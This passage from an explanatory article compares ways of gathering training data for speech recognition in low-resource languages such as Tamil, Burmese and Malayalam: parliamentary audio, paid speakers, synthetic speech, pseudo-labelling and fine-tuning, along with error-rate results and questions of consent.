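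The method works worst where people need it most, because a recogniser that performs very poorly in a language can't find the matching passages. Asonitis and colleagues fine-tuned the recogniser on the segments it did match, then searched the same audio again. This tripled the usable hours of Burmese. Usable Tamil audio from Sri Lanka's parliament rose from 134 hours to 204, and a third search added only three more.

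They did not report accuracy in Tamil. In Malayalam, a closely related language, WER fell only from 100.6% to 79.1% with 57 hours of recordings from the Kerala assembly. Shrutilipi, a collection of All India Radio news broadcasts, is a larger source for Tamil, with 790 hours under a licence that permits reuse. But newsreaders and politicians speak formally, so a recogniser trained on their speech may still transcribe phone calls poorly.

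### Paying people to talk

Developers usually have to pay for recordings of ordinary speech in languages that have few. Meta commissioned recordings for Omnilingual ASR, aiming for an hour of speech from each of ten people per language. Local organisations recruited the speakers and offered them a choice of more than 1,500 questions, such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and went on to describe the nesting habits of local species. The training set includes 3,350 hours from this project, in 348 languages.

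Transcribing the speech was often harder than recording it. Some speakers were less comfortable writing their language than speaking it, so other people typed the transcripts or wrote them by hand to be digitised later. Spelling varied, and some transcripts didn't match their recordings. When Meta had other speakers check samples from 206 languages, they found the wrong language code in 20.

Keren and colleagues compared a model trained without the new recordings to one trained with them and another 1,940 hours that Meta had funded through Mozilla's Common Voice. On new recordings held back for testing, the average CER in languages with no other training data fell from 47.0% to 22.6%. It fell more, from 39.5% to 11.5%, in the thirteen languages that already had recordings from other sources, probably because those older recordings were mostly clean, read speech.

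These results suggest that adding recordings reduces errors much more than rebalancing does, though the comparison is rough. In the seven sampling runs described earlier, every model had the commissioned recordings, and only their weight in training changed. Moving from natural sampling to equal shares lowered CER on that collection by 5.2 points, from 29.3% to 24.1%. Adding the recordings lowered it by 24 to 28 points. The two experiments used different models and slightly different test sets, and adding recordings also changes each language's share of training, but these differences would not easily explain such a large gap.

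India has similar projects. Vaani is collecting natural speech in more than 100 languages of the subcontinent. The phone conversations in *Voice of India* also came from paid speakers, but they are only used for testing. In Africa, a consortium of universities and a Nigerian non-profit has contributed 7,200 hours of speech in 13 languages, with Gates Foundation funding.

#### Who controls the recordings

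Paying speakers doesn't guarantee that they have agreed freely. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers may feel financial pressure to take part, although they saw no sign of it, and that some communities would rather volunteer. They told speakers to leave out personal details. Meta has published the commissioned recordings for anyone to use, so a community can build its own recogniser, but others can also build one for surveillance. A community can't realistically withdraw the recordings once others have copied them. Keren and colleagues suggest using the recogniser in community-run archives, which would keep later recordings under local control.

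Permission to use parliamentary and broadcast speech usually comes from the institution or from copyright law. Asonitis and colleagues list a legal basis for each source, including exemptions for official documents and, for Romansh, an agreement with the Swiss broadcaster. They publish only the transcripts, timestamps and links to the audio for Radio Free Asia. They were still waiting for permission from Radio Free Europe, whose terms restrict AI training. The collection also includes trials at the International Criminal Court, where witnesses did not give evidence to train a speech recogniser, though the court records may be free to copy.

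### Machine-made speech and transcripts

Developers can also generate speech from text, which costs much less than recruiting speakers, and the text serves as a correct transcript. The generated speech mainly adds words to the training data. In experiments on Min Nan, a Chinese language, *Enhancing Low-Resource ASR through Versatile TTS* (2024) found that the variety of sentences affected accuracy more than the variety of voices. Many sentences in a limited number of voices worked better than one sentence in each of many voices, though too few voices gave poor results.

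A speech synthesiser needs recordings of its own. For a Tamil synthesiser in a children's language tutor, researchers in Singapore used 63 hours of recordings from one adult and an hour and a half from 52 children. Synthetic speech is therefore hard to use for a language without such recordings. It can also outweigh real speech in the training data, so Kuzmenko and colleagues limited its share for Kyrgyz and Kazakh.

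Pseudo-labelling adds real voices, but the recogniser has to transcribe them itself. This can work well once the recogniser is reasonably accurate in a language. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, a recogniser with ten hours of human-transcribed speech from 120 people labelled further speech for its own training. Increasing that extra speech from 100 to 860 hours cut WER from 23% to 15.5%. With only 24 people in the transcribed set, the same increase cut WER from 28% to 19%, so the wider range of voices still mattered. Such gains are much less likely in a language the recogniser transcribes very poorly, because of the feedback loop described earlier.

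### Ten examples or ten hours

Omnilingual ASR can also make some use of new recordings without further training. Keren and colleagues trained one version, in many languages, to transcribe a recording when given several other recordings in the same language with their transcripts. This version can then transcribe a language for which it had no transcripts in training, if the user supplies such examples along with the speech.

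The test covered 32 languages left out of the recogniser's training. With ten examples, the average character error rate was 14.4%. Without examples, a model with the same kind of decoder scored 31.0%, and a different type of model scored 26.3%. The usual comparison is with the 26.3% figure, so it may understate how much the examples helped.

Much of the benefit seems to be in spelling. For the German phrase *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"), the model wrote "vas komt als nekstes" without examples and "was komt als nächstes" with them, leaving one mistake. The examples came from the same collection as the test recording, and half of the 32 languages were well resourced, so a community that records on its own phones may get worse results. An error rate of 14.4% still leaves many words wrong.

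Fine-tuning a model for a single language is worthwhile with five to ten hours of transcribed speech. Keren and colleagues did this for 11 languages, starting from their smallest shared recogniser, which has 300 million weights. The average character error rate fell from 20.0% to 10.3%, slightly better than the 11.7% of their largest shared model. Fine-tuning each model took about an hour on 32 graphics processors.

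The fine-tuning used only recordings the shared recogniser had already trained on, so it is an extreme form of rebalancing in which one language gets all the training. It halved the error rate, so not every gain from fine-tuning comes from new data. But the resulting model serves only that language, and such a gain isn't guaranteed. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), fine-tuning Whisper on ten hours or less per language brought no statistically significant improvement. At first it made the transcripts worse, mainly by inserting extra words.

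### 2,800 hours of Tamil

The largest Tamil effort here, also from Singapore, is *SingaKids* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the children's language tutor mentioned above, which asks pupils to describe pictures aloud. Liu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 2,800 hours of local Tamil and 1,000 hours of Malay, from more than 1,000 native speakers of different ages.

| Test | Whisper large-v3 | After fine-tuning |
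|---|---|---|
| Tamil, Bloom Speech | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Tamil, children | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| Malay, conversation | 40.5% | 28.4% |
| Malay, children | 20.3% | 5.1% |

WER in Tamil fell by 31% on one test and 42% on the other. These results can't be compared with the 100-point improvement that Polyglot-Lion got from 216 hours, because the two studies share no Tamil test, and Whisper could already transcribe Tamil when Liu and colleagues started, while Qwen3-ASR could not. Even the original Whisper's 10.3% is far below the 58% to 75% that Dang and Ngo measured for its smaller version on other Tamil tests, so the recordings or the scoring must differ a great deal.

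Liu and colleagues compared their model only with the original Whisper, so their results don't show how many of the 2,800 hours the model needed. If Tamil followed the *WorldSpeech* curve, most of the improvement would have come in the first few hundred hours. But that curve comes from models trained mainly on adults speaking in parliaments and on the radio. Recognition of children's speech improved most in both languages, and repeating recordings of adults doesn't add any children's speech.
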